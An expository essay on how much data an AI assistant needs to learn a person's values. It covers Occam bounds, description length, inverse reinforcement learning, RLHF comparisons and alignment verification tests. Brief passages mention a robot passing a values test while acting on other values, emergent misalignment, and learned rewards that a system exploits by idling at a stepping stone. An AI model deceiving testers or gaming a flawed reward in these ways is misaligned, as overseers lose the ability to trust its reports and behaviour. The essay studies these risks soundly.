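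Halving still works when infinitely many values are possible, as they are here, where Maria's private reward in each situation can be any number from −1 to 1. If the assistant can design the tasks, it can let her either stay in a situation or leave for a neutral one with reward 0, and add a known bonus or penalty for staying. Her choice shows whether her private reward plus the bonus or penalty is above or below zero, which halves the range of possible values. If each demonstration reveals what she would do from every situation, it halves the range for all of them at once, and seven demonstrations are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

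Usually the assistant can't design the tasks. In Amin and colleagues' second setting, it proposes a plan for whatever task comes up, and Maria shows it the best plan only if its own is worse by more than ε. The assistant keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the reward functions still possible, and plans as if the reward function at the centre were hers. Each correction rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the assistant fits a new, smaller one around what remains. With d unknown rewards, it needs at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) corrections, or about 1,570 for ten rewards and ε = 0.01. This bound holds even if an adversary picks the tasks, though an adversary can always force on the order of d log(1/ε) corrections. But the bound doesn't limit when the corrections come. If Maria's tasks are all alike for years, the assistant can copy her without learning much about her values, and then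 make its next mistake on an unfamiliar and important task.

### Whether finite precision is enough

A designer might say that every class is finite in practice, because computers store numbers with finite precision. Joshi and colleagues make this point about reward models. A model with P parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32P) versions, so log₂ N is at most 32P.

The assumption is true, but it restricts very little by itself. The set of all possible patterns of answers to n questions is also finite, with 2^n members. For that set, the bound requires at least 0.69n/ε answers, which is more than the n answers that would settle every question directly. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters and ε = 0.01, it requires about 18 trillion answers, while a person answering one question every second for 80 years would give 2.5 billion.

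The bound can greatly overstate how many answers a learner needs, because it counts two candidates separately even if they hardly ever disagree. If Maria accepts any pay rise above some threshold and we store the threshold in 32 bits, the bound gives about 2,500 answers for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, while the direct argument for thresholds shows that 299 are enough. Joshi and colleagues call counting parameters crude and leave open how many examples continuous classes require. Finite precision makes the theorem applicable, but it is useful only if the logarithm of the list's length is small. That requires an assumption about people, for instance that they fall into a few types, and finite precision is no evidence for it.

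### When the true values are not on the list

If Maria's values are missing from the list, crossing out every candidate that errs will probably empty it eventually, which shows the designer that something is wrong. Halving gives no such warning, because with 2^20 candidates and perfectly even splits, every possible sequence of 20 answers leaves exactly one candidate. The assistant would reach a definite conclusion even if Maria had tossed a coin for each answer. The designer can test the remaining candidate on new, randomly chosen questions without assuming that Maria's values are on the list. A candidate that is wrong on at least 1% of questions has less than a 5% chance of correctly predicting her answers to 299 of them.

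If the candidate fails, the assistant can fall back on the candidate that disagrees least with Maria's answers, but giving up realizability means it needs more answers and gets a weaker guarantee. Karlin shows that ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²) random answers are enough to measure every candidate's error rate to within ε. For a million candidates, with ε and δ as before, this takes about 87,500 answers instead of 1,680. The assistant's choice is then at most two percentage points worse than the best candidate, however poor that candidate is.

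With examples instead of yes-or-no answers, even this weaker guarantee can fail. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) prove this in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, using three candidates and a single repeated question. Suppose letters can be formal, friendly or funny, and under each candidate a different two of these styles are acceptable. Maria's examples are split equally among the three styles. On days when she sends a formal or friendly letter, both of those styles are actually acceptable, but on days when she sends a funny one, only funny letters are. The candidate "formal or friendly" is therefore wrong on a third of days. An assistant that writes funny letters a fraction p of the time, regardless of the day, is wrong on a fraction 1/3 + p/3 of days.

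The assistant would do best never to write funny letters, but the examples would look the same if formal or friendly letters were the odd ones out. It must use some style at least a third of the time, and if that style is the odd one out, it makes at least one more mistake every nine days than the best candidate, however long it watches. Pour and colleagues show that if Maria also tells the assistant whether each of its own letters was acceptable, the extra mistakes over T days grow only about as fast as the square root of T, so their daily rate falls towards zero.

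A designer who worries about leaving out Maria's values can also lengthen the list. Going from a million candidates to a trillion raises the number of random answers only from about 1,680 to 3,060, and weighting candidates by simplicity allows an infinite list. The obstacle is computation, because a direct implementation of Joshi and colleagues' learner must store and update a weight for every candidate. If each candidate consists of ten 32-bit numbers, there are 2^320 candidates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

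## The assumption that human values have a short description

The list of candidates can be infinite if the assistant requires more evidence for complicated candidates than for simple ones. We can measure how complicated a value system is by its description length K, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that reads a question and prints the person's answer. The assumption is that K is small for human values, so that a short program generates all of Maria's likes and dislikes, however varied they look.

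### The Occam bound

The resulting guarantee is known as the Occam bound, after the old advice to prefer simple explanations. A bad rule still survives m random answers with probability at most e^(−εm), but instead of tolerating the same risk from every candidate, we now tolerate a risk of only δ/2^K from a rule of K bits. Even over infinitely many rules, these risks add up to at most δ, as long as no program is the beginning of another. (Toss a coin for each bit and stop when the tosses spell out a complete program. Any given program of K bits comes up with probability 1/2^K, and the probabilities of different outcomes can't add up to more than 1.) We can therefore trust a rule of K bits that fits all the answers once e^(−εm) is at most δ/2^K, which means

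m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) proves the same bound for programs of one fixed length. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, a rule of 1,000 bits needs about 70,000 answers, and a rule of a million bits needs about 69 million. In ordinary text, 1,000 bits is a sentence or two and a million bits is a novella. If Maria answered one question a minute for eight hours a day, the shorter rule would take her five months and the longer one almost 400 years.

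The theorem requires no assumption about how Maria decides, because it applies to any short rule that fits her answers, even one unlike her reasoning. The designer needs to assume simplicity only to promise beforehand that such a rule exists. Otherwise the designer can wait to see how short a rule the assistant finds. If the best rule for 70,000 answers has 10,000 bits, the error bound is 10% instead of 1%. If the assistant can only store every answer, at one bit each, the bound is 69%, which is worse than guessing.

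Maria's slips make this harder, because a short rule is unlikely to reproduce random ones. At the rate that applies when no rule fits perfectly, choosing among all rules of 1,000 bits takes about 3.5 million answers. If her slips are regular enough for a short rule to capture, the rule will describe them along with her values, and we can't tell which is which from the rule's length.

### Short in which language?

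A program's length depends on the programming language. We can run a program from one language in another by putting a translator in front of it, so changing the language changes K by at most the length of the translator. Theorists usually ignore this constant, but a designer can't, because a translator of 10,000 bits adds about 693,000 answers when ε is 1%.

A designer could even invent a language in which a single bit stands for Maria's values. This would help only if the designer already knew them, because any language can describe at most 2^1,000 rules in 1,000 bits or fewer, and a short description given to one rule can't be used for another. The designer must also choose the language before seeing the answers, or the calculation above no longer holds. The choice of language is therefore a guess about which values are likely.

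The length of a description also depends on background knowledge. "She wants to be home for dinner with her children" is a short description for a listener who knows what homes, dinners and children are. Goldberg and colleagues define a conditional version of K, the length of the shortest program that produces an object when the program also receives other information as input. The length of that input isn't counted. Here, the input is whatever the assistant knew before Maria's first answer. So we can't say whether human values are simple without saying what the learner already knows, and much of the disagreement about their simplicity comes from leaving this out.

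### What fits through the genome

One argument for simplicity starts from evolution. A human genome has about 3 billion letters from an alphabet of four, which makes 6 billion bits, and it has to specify livers and kneecaps as well as desires. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on an alignment forum, argues that evolution squeezed motivation through a few narrow channels, so that tiny genetic changes could alter behaviour, and that only this makes human values learnable. People often cite the inconsistency of human values as a reason to think them unlearnable. The post treats it as a good sign, because inconsistency is what we should expect when evolution compresses something and loses detail. (Its own calculation counts features instead of bits.)

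The genome's total capacity of 6 billion bits is too loose a limit to be useful, since the Occam bound would then require more than 400 billion answers. The argument needs an estimate of only the part that concerns motivation. The post mentions one from the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who speaks of thousands of lines of pseudocode in the brainstem's "steering system". At 3,000 lines of 40 characters each, that is about a million bits, which would require 69 million answers. An assistant that already knew what all humans share, and had to learn only what is peculiar to Maria, would need far fewer.

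A commenter on the post raised a more serious objection. The genome may specify what the brain finds rewarding, but Maria's values are what her brain learned from those rewards over a lifetime of particular experiences. In the same way, a simple training objective can leave an AI with complicated values if its training data are complicated. So the values may need a long description even if the reward function is short. The commenter also doubted that the genome explains whatever simplicity human values have, since any effective learning system must favour simple solutions. The point about experience seems right, since DNA doesn't determine which football club a person will love.

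The same commenter added that a few bits might be enough with unlimited computing power, because simple physical laws produced both the genome and the experiences. A program could simulate the universe until Maria appeared, though it would still need some bits to pick her out. No assistant could run such a program, so a useful definition of description length must limit running time as well as size. Goldberg and colleagues survey several measures that do.

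### Values that follow from other values

People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to show an attitude towards. Most, for example, have never shown by their behaviour how they feel about a scorpion in their bedroom. An AI has to predict the attitudes people haven't shown, and the more outcomes it can bring about, the more it has to predict. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. Statistics from other people help with music recommendations, but not with highly personal situations or unprecedented technologies and catastrophes.

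Yet de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a complete stranger, would not want the scorpion. The cousin presumably values health, and scorpions endanger it. On this view most values are instrumental, which means that people hold them because of what an outcome leads to, and we can calculate them from more basic ones. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus its impact on each outcome x that it directly affects:

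impact of o on x = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x if o) − P(x if not o)).

Here V is the person's total valuation and P is the probability the person assigns. Suppose Maria would give up 100 units of reward to avoid the flu and believes a vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Vaccination is then worth 6 units to her, even if she has never thought about it. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

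De Font-Reaulx criticises ordinary utility functions for recording how much Maria values the vaccination but not why. An assistant that tracked her reasons would be less likely to mistake her interest in job interviews for a love of interviews. In terms of description length, the proposal replaces an enormous table of valuations with a list of intrinsic values and a model of the world, and the assistant can learn most of the model from other sources.

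We don't know how short the list of intrinsic values is. De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex, and cites neuroscience in which brains appear to compute expected value. But a brain could compute expected value from three basic goods or from three thousand. The scorpion is also an easy case, because almost everyone wants to avoid venom. It would be much harder to predict whether Macron's cousin would accept duller colleagues for a shorter commute. The probabilities must also be the person's own, including the mistaken ones. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. Every such belief that the assistant can't guess makes the description longer.

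### Complexity and fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, has long argued that human values have no short description. He also argues that they are fragile, meaning that leaving out one component can destroy nearly all the value of the result. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom. Such a mind might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated over and over.

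Complex values take more data to learn, and fragile values make it risky to settle for an approximation. A rule that left out boredom could still predict 99% of Maria's answers, because few job offers would involve repeating the same perfect afternoon forever. The rule would satisfy the Occam bound, but it could be disastrous if used by a system powerful enough to offer her that afternoon forever.

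The evidence for complexity is mainly examples of simple goals that go wrong. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, repeats Yudkowsky's example of a superintelligence that measures happiness by smiles and covers everything in reach with microscopic smiley faces. Petersen adds that if anyone could state human values exactly and briefly, there would be much less moral disagreement. These are good reasons to doubt that 1,000 bits are enough, because the goals and principles people propose are usually about that long. They are much weaker evidence against a million-bit rule, which nobody has tried to write out.

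Petersen suggests that a complicated value might be a blend of many simple ones, each of which takes only a few lines of code. Smiles alone are a poor guide to happiness, but a system that also had to account for laughter, contented sighs, people's own reports and brain scans, and to balance them against one another, might have to look for what underlies them all. Somebody still has to find the right ingredients and proportions, which Petersen calls the recipe problem, and a long recipe makes for a long description. He also points out that a blend can be simple to write down but take far too long to optimise. The rules of chess fit on a page, although nobody can work out perfect play from them, and Maria's values may look messy for the same reason.

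### Whether morality has a pattern

Some moral philosophers doubt that there is a rule to find. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If Maria has borrowed a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to give it back to him, but not if he stole it from a library. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no code of conduct, however subtle, could capture what a virtuous person knows, because applying it mechanically would sooner or later seem wrong.

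A rule can have exceptions and still be short. "Return what you borrowed, unless the lender stole it" covers the case of a stolen book, and a program can contain thousands of such conditions. Moral particularism threatens learnability only if there are infinitely many exceptions with nothing in common.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against that possibility in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn moral terms such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new acts. They couldn't do this if right acts had nothing in common at the level of non-moral facts. The coin-flip argument supports their argument, since no learner, human or artificial, can extend a patternless set of answers to new cases.

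But a learnable pattern need not have a short description. In the earlier example, Maria would accept exactly one of a million jobs, so the assistant learns everything about her values from a single "yes". If each advert were as long as a novel, a description of the job she wants might take millions of bits, but one "yes" would still be enough, because the assistant could read the description from the advert. The VC dimension is 1 whether the adverts are short or long. Goldberg and colleagues describe a more general version, called sample compression, in which a learner keeps a few examples as a summary and reconstructs a whole rule from them, even though the rule may have no short description of its own. Every class of finite VC dimension allows this, with a limit on the size of the summary that depends only on the dimension.

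A concept that someone has learned must have a description relative to that learner. Suppose a child acquired the concept of unfairness from 10,000 examples of 1,000 bits each. Those 10 million bits, together with a description of how the child's brain learns, specify the concept. Someone with a similar brain would need only the examples, but an assistant that starts without human reactions would also need the description of how the child learns. This fits McDowell's suggestion that an outsider who doesn't share the concerns behind a moral concept may see no pattern in its use.

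Jackson, Pettit and Smith can therefore be right that there is a pattern, and McDowell can also be right that nobody could write it down as a code. A rule of 10 million bits would be a pattern, but nobody could recite it, and the Occam bound would require about 690 million answers.

### A direction for goodness

Language models seem to provide more direct evidence that goodness is simple. Another commenter on the bottleneck post cites research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write bad code also starts to give false medical advice and support Hitler. A model represents text as a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed proportion in which those numbers can change together. Often one direction, or a few, controls the whole change in behavior. The commenter takes this as a sign that a very small part of the model's internal space underlies its understanding of morality.

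The reply was that a model probably has a direction for elephants too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The number measures how strongly "elephant" is present, and interpreting it requires everything the model has learned about trunks, tusks and Africa.

The Occam bound shows how much description length matters. Suppose Maria accepts a job whenever its position along a known goodness direction is above a threshold that takes 16 bits to specify. The bound is then about 1,400 answers. If the assistant has the model but must also specify the direction, as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the bound rises to 4.5 million. If it has no model and must specify one with 8 billion parameters of 8 bits each, the bound is 4.4 trillion.

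Maria's values are the same in all three calculations. An assistant built on the model can use the lowest figure, because the model existed before she answered any questions. But the direction reflects what the model learned from other people's writing to treat as good, and each correction needed to match Maria's values makes the description longer.

The commenter who had raised the evidence accepted much of this and instead proposed the model's size as an upper limit on K. If an 8-gigabyte model represents goodness decently along with everything else it has learned, then a description of goodness must fit into 8 gigabytes. This does limit K, but the last calculation shows that the limit is much too high to make learning from scratch practical.

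### Finding the short rule

Even if a short rule exists, the assistant has to find it. Trying every program of 1,000 bits is hopeless, and no algorithm can compute K for every object. Theorists therefore limit the rule's running time or size and ask how hard the search becomes. Their answers rely on conjectures, one of which was found to be false in October 2026.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power of order n log log n / √(log n), which is less than exponential. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis.

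This is still far slower than polynomial time. The conjecture that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm (P ≠ NP) was still open in December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for 3-SAT, so NP-hardness is still a reason to think a problem has no fast method.

Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* that it is NP-hard to find the smallest logic circuit that fits a given set of labelled examples, a result directly relevant to Occam's razor. Goldberg and colleagues report that nobody has shown it to be NP-hard to decide whether a program of a given length can print a given string within a time limit. But there is no efficient way to decide this if secure one-way functions exist, as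 much of cryptography assumes.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that a learner may have to choose between few examples and fast computation. In their class, each rule contains the solution to a logic puzzle. One informative example reveals the puzzle, so a learner with unlimited time can solve it and obtain the whole rule. A fast learner needs enough further examples to reveal most of the solution, piece by piece. The class has VC dimension 1, but if RP ≠ NP (a conjecture close to P ≠ NP that allows for randomised algorithms), no efficient learner can learn it from a number of examples that depends only on the dimension.

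The table shows what the refutation changed.

| Task | Conjecture behind the hardness result | Position since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the smallest circuit that fits the answers | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Finding the shortest time-limited program for a string | One-way functions exist | Unchanged |
| Learning fast from as few examples as the VC dimension allows | RP ≠ NP | Unchanged |
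| Blanc and colleagues' sharper version, with exponential time | Randomised ETH | Support lost |
| Learning monotone formulas | Randomised ETH | Support lost |
| Finding the smallest branching program | ETH | Support lost |

Monotone formulas are a natural model of some values, because changing an input from "no" to "yes" never turns acceptance into refusal, just as an extra benefit shouldn't make Maria reject a job. Cavalar and colleagues showed under randomised ETH that learning these formulas takes more than polynomial time, even if the learner may use considerably larger monotone circuits. Branching programs are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. In *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem is ETH-hard*, Glinskih and Riazanov (2024) showed under ETH that finding the smallest branching program for a partly specified rule takes more than polynomial time.

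*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results based on ETH still hold in slightly weaker form under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the new algorithms don't contradict. A similar substitution should work for the result on monotone formulas. Cavalar and colleagues turn a puzzle with n variables into a learning problem of size about 2^√n, so a learner only slightly slower than polynomial would solve the puzzle faster than the older hypothesis permits. The result on branching programs looks harder to recover because its bound exceeds polynomial time only by a log log factor in the exponent, and Brunner and colleagues warn that their method can't preserve logarithmic factors there.

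All these results concern the worst case, and nobody designed Maria's values to be hard to learn. The assistant also doesn't need the shortest rule, since the Occam bound applies to whatever rule it finds. If it finds a 10,000-bit rule when a 1,000-bit rule would have been enough, it needs about 693,000 answers instead of 70,000.

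## The assumption that values are weighted sums of known features

A designer can avoid the search for a short rule by fixing the rule's form in advance. The usual choice in value learning is a weighted sum. The designer lists k measurable properties of outcomes, called features, and assumes that Maria's reward for an outcome o is

r(o) = w·φ(o) = w₁φ₁(o) + w₂φ₂(o) + … + wₖφₖ(o),

where φ₁(o) to φₖ(o) are the values of the features and the weights w₁ to wₖ express how much she cares about each. The assistant knows the features and has to learn only the weights. Suppose the features are monthly pay in hundreds of euros, daily hours of commuting and a score for the colleagues. Weights of 1, −3 and 2 then mean that another hour on the train is as bad for her as losing 300 euros, or as colleagues who score a point and a half lower.

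This assumption makes learning much easier. Maria prefers job A to job B when w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) is positive. Each question is a point in k-dimensional space, and her weights define a plane through the origin that separates her yeses from her noes. The class of such planes has VC dimension at most k. With 50 features, the assistant therefore needs only about 1,060 random answers, the number calculated earlier for a class of dimension 50. This holds even if there are infinitely many possible jobs, a case where the rationality axioms alone gave no guarantee.

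The assumption allows for nonlinear preferences, because only the weights have to enter linearly. If the third hour of commuting bothers Maria more than the first, the designer can add the square of the commute as a feature. If she tolerates dull work only among good colleagues, the designer can add a feature for that combination. Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that with a separate feature for every situation and action, a weighted sum can express any reward function. But the assistant would then have to learn a separate weight for each feature, and the assumption would no longer help. Even 20 yes-or-no properties form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. The restrictive part of the assumption is that k is modest and that someone can list the features before learning begins. The theorems take this list as given, but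 how many features real preferences require is an empirical question.

Economists make the same assumption about shopping. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) consider a buyer who assigns a fixed value to a unit of each of d goods. She buys them in order of value per euro until her budget runs out. They prove that about d/ε observed purchases are enough to predict her future ones with error rate ε, and that no method can do it with substantially fewer. The previous bound was d²/ε. For 50 goods and an error rate of 5%, this reduces the number of purchases needed from about 50,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Beigman and Vohra showed that no finite number is enough if we assume only that more is better and that extra units add less and less value.

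In a plain weighted sum, the tenth pair of shoes is worth as much as the first. Balcan and colleagues also let the value of each good decline in up to κ steps. If the learner knows where the steps are, each one acts as a further feature, and the number of purchases the learner needs rises to about κd/ε. A weighted sum of quantities also can't represent the fact that a left shoe is useless without the right one. Balcan and colleagues use a different formula for goods that are useful only in fixed proportions. This formula is even easier to learn, because a single purchase reveals the proportions.

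### Matching averages instead of finding weights

Abbeel and Ng wanted computers to learn tasks such as driving from demonstrations. Both researchers could drive competently, but they didn't believe they could say exactly how to weigh speed against distance from the curb. In their setting, later rewards count less, shrinking by a constant discount factor γ with each time step. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, so the total value of a plan is also a weighted sum, w·μ, where w lists the weights and μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature.

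The assistant can therefore act well without knowing the weights. If it plans Maria's working weeks and its plan produces the same average amounts of pay, commuting and evenings at home as her own plan, the two plans are equally good for her, whatever her weights are. If the amounts differ, the loss is at most the length of the weight vector w times the distance between the two lists of amounts. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. A plan whose amounts are within a distance ε of Maria's is then at most ε worse than hers.

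Their algorithm finds such a plan through rounds of guessing. It starts with an arbitrary plan and looks for the weights under which Maria's behaviour beats that plan by the widest margin. It computes the best plan for those weights, adds it to a collection, and looks for weights under which Maria beats every plan in the collection. Once no weights give her an advantage of more than ε, some random mixture of the plans comes within ε of her totals. The number of rounds grows only slightly faster than k. The weights from the last round may be very different from Maria's.

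Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a driving simulator with 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned to imitate all five, including one that involved hitting as many cars as possible. They could judge the results only qualitatively, since nobody had specified a true reward. The learner does about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards, but no better.

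Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* shows how a learner can outperform the demonstrator if the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. Their algorithm looks for the plan with the greatest advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights. If a plan gives Maria more pay, less commuting and more evenings at home than she managed herself, it is better under any weights with the right signs, so the algorithm can prefer it without learning how she trades them off.

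### How many demonstrations are enough

The assistant has to estimate Maria's totals from a sample of her behaviour. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most ε if the number m of demonstrations satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true mean. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ). If the assistant estimates every total to within ε/(2√k), the whole list is within ε/2 of the truth, which leaves ε/2 for the algorithm's own error. The chance that a given estimate is off by more than ε/(2√k) is at most 2e^(−mε²(1 − γ)²/(2k)). Multiplying this bound by k, setting the result equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

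The table gives the result for an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05. A discount factor of 0.9 means looking about 10 steps ahead, and 0.99 means about 100.

| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* relies on the last of these figures in arguing that if complex values take at least 20 billion samples to learn, "we are doomed". But Abbeel and Ng prove only that this many demonstrations are sufficient, and far fewer will do.

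One reason is that the estimates don't have to become more precise as the number of features grows. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so if every total is off by at most ε, the weighted sum is also off by at most ε. Syed and Schapire use this to prove that 18/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough, leaving aside errors of computation, and they believe that the same holds for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The number of demonstrations required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For 1,000 features and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 191 million, down from 21 billion under the older formula. Going from 10 features to 1,000 less than doubles the requirement, compared with a 177-fold increase under the older formula.

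The post also describes an ε of 0.1 as a 10% tolerance of regret, but ε is an absolute amount. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total can reach 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 with 0.99, so a loss of 0.1 is 1% or 0.1% of the maximum, respectively. If the tolerated loss is 10% of the maximum, ε(1 − γ) is 0.1 for either discount factor, and Syed and Schapire's formula requires about 19,000 demonstrations for 1,000 features and 11,000 for ten.

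That is still more than Maria would want to provide, but these numbers may be much too high. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, on a grid with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the learner came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations. Their formula, with ε and δ as in the table, gives about a billion for that experiment.

### Comparisons and coverage

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from comparisons of responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which are the numbers a pretrained model computes just before its last layer. In practice, developers often retrain the earlier layers as well, which changes the features. The paper also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, although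 the mistakes people actually make may not fit it.

The standard method is again to choose the weights by maximum likelihood. Zhu and colleagues show that with n comparisons its error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the error. The constant in the error bound grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because people almost always pick the better of two very unequal options, so their choices give little information about how large the difference is.

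This formula bounds the typical error in the predicted difference between two options, but only for the kinds of pairs that people compared. An assistant that maximises the learned reward may choose an option that rarely appears in those comparisons. Suppose Maria has compared thousands of office jobs with one another, but has compared a start-up job with an office job only once. The start-up would be worse for her by one unit of reward, so under Bradley–Terry she has a 27% chance of picking it by mistake. If she does, maximum likelihood gives start-ups as high a weight as the designer allows, and the assistant chooses one for her. Her average loss is therefore about 0.27, however many office jobs she has compared. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which the average loss from maximum likelihood is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

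Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism as a remedy. The assistant keeps all weights that fit the data reasonably well and judges each option by its lowest reward under any of those weights, measured relative to a familiar option such as a typical office job. After a single comparison, the weight for start-ups is very uncertain, so their lowest reward is poor and the assistant recommends an office job. With this method, the loss shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ))/n), multiplied by a coefficient that is small when the data cover the features of the best option well. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

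Pessimism can't make up for missing data. If a start-up would be the best job for Maria, the coefficient is huge and the pessimistic assistant will still recommend an office job. An assistant that can choose its questions should ask about the pairs whose differences its earlier questions covered least, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. Here, that means asking about start-ups.

More recent theory relaxes the coverage condition but keeps the linear reward. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume only that the part of any response's features not covered by the data shrinks as the data grow. They prove that the loss then falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. Training the model by T steps of gradient ascent adds a term of order T^(−1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as many steps. However, they suppose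 that the true reward of each response to the n prompts is available during training, so their theorem covers generalising from those prompts to new ones but not learning what people value in the first place.

### Certifying a system with a few questions

When a person and a robot share features, the person can check the robot's values with a short test. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if every plan that is best by the robot's reward is also best by the human's. They assume the robot maximises a weighted sum of the shared features. Whenever one action is best for the human and another is not, the first must also score higher under the robot's weights. Each such pair puts one linear condition on the robot's weights, and a robot that meets all the conditions is aligned even if its weights differ from the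 human's. The tester can ask for the robot's reward in at most k suitable situations, solve the resulting equations for its weights and check the conditions.

Two questions are sometimes enough to check that a robot shares a human's values. In one example, a robot on an island gains 50 points for reaching a goal, and loses 1 for each step on land and 50 for each step in the water. The tester asks whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than in the water. If the assumptions hold, any robot that answers both correctly will behave as the human wants. Brown and colleagues also prove that a two-question test can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments, provided the tester can build any environment and see everything the robot would do there.

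If the tester can only observe actions, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation. Asking about its preferences helps only if the answers reflect the reward that drives its actions, since a robot that gave the approved answers but acted on other values would pass the test.

The tester may also be unable to state her own weights. Brown and colleagues therefore built tests from comparisons in a driving simulator. With a simulated person, the best tests were completely accurate, and one needed only six questions. With real people's preferences, a pilot test was 72% accurate. Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the features are shared. They defend it partly by pointing to robots that can detect when their features fail to explain a person's behavior and ask about the missing feature.

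### When the list is incomplete

If the list of features is nearly right, its errors add a limited amount to the loss in absolute terms. Suppose Maria's reward is a weighted sum of the listed features plus a remainder that never exceeds 0.01. In Syed and Schapire's analysis, the remainder adds at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − γ) to the loss, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, that is 2 out of a possible 100.

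But a loss of 2 is severe if even the best plan earns only 3. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example of such a loss. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the system must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The learned reward is correct except that it also gives a twentieth of the large reward for each time step spent at a stepping stone on the way. If a full round trip to the goal takes more than 20 time steps, the system earns more learned reward by waiting at the stepping stone forever.

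A missing feature can leave a large remainder. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure this danger by the teaching risk. They scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. If the learner sees some features and not others, the teaching risk is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the hidden features. It ranges from 0, if Maria cares only about features the learner sees, to 1, if she cares only about hidden ones. If her weights are 0.6 on pay and 0.8 on colleagues, a learner that sees only pay has a teaching risk of 0.8. Even if the learner matches Maria on every feature it sees, its plan can be worse than hers by up to the teaching risk times the greatest possible distance between two plans' feature totals.

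Haug and colleagues illustrate this with five cells in a row, whose rewards are proportional to −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1. The expert walks to the right-hand end and then alternates between the two best cells. The learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell, which has reward 0, so the teaching risk is 1. A learner that walks to the left-hand end and alternates between the two worst cells spends as much time in the middle cell as the expert does. It therefore matches the expert on the only feature it sees, while doing the opposite of what the expert wants.

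The expert can limit the harm by giving a worse demonstration. If she alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the worst plan that matches hers alternates between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour.

The expert can also tell the learner about another feature. In simulations, Haug and colleagues found that adding whichever feature most reduced the teaching risk worked much better than adding features at random. They also found that learners often did well despite a high teaching risk. But the expert must know the weights on the hidden features to calculate the risk, and people who knew their own weights would have little need for value learning.

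### Optimising an incomplete list

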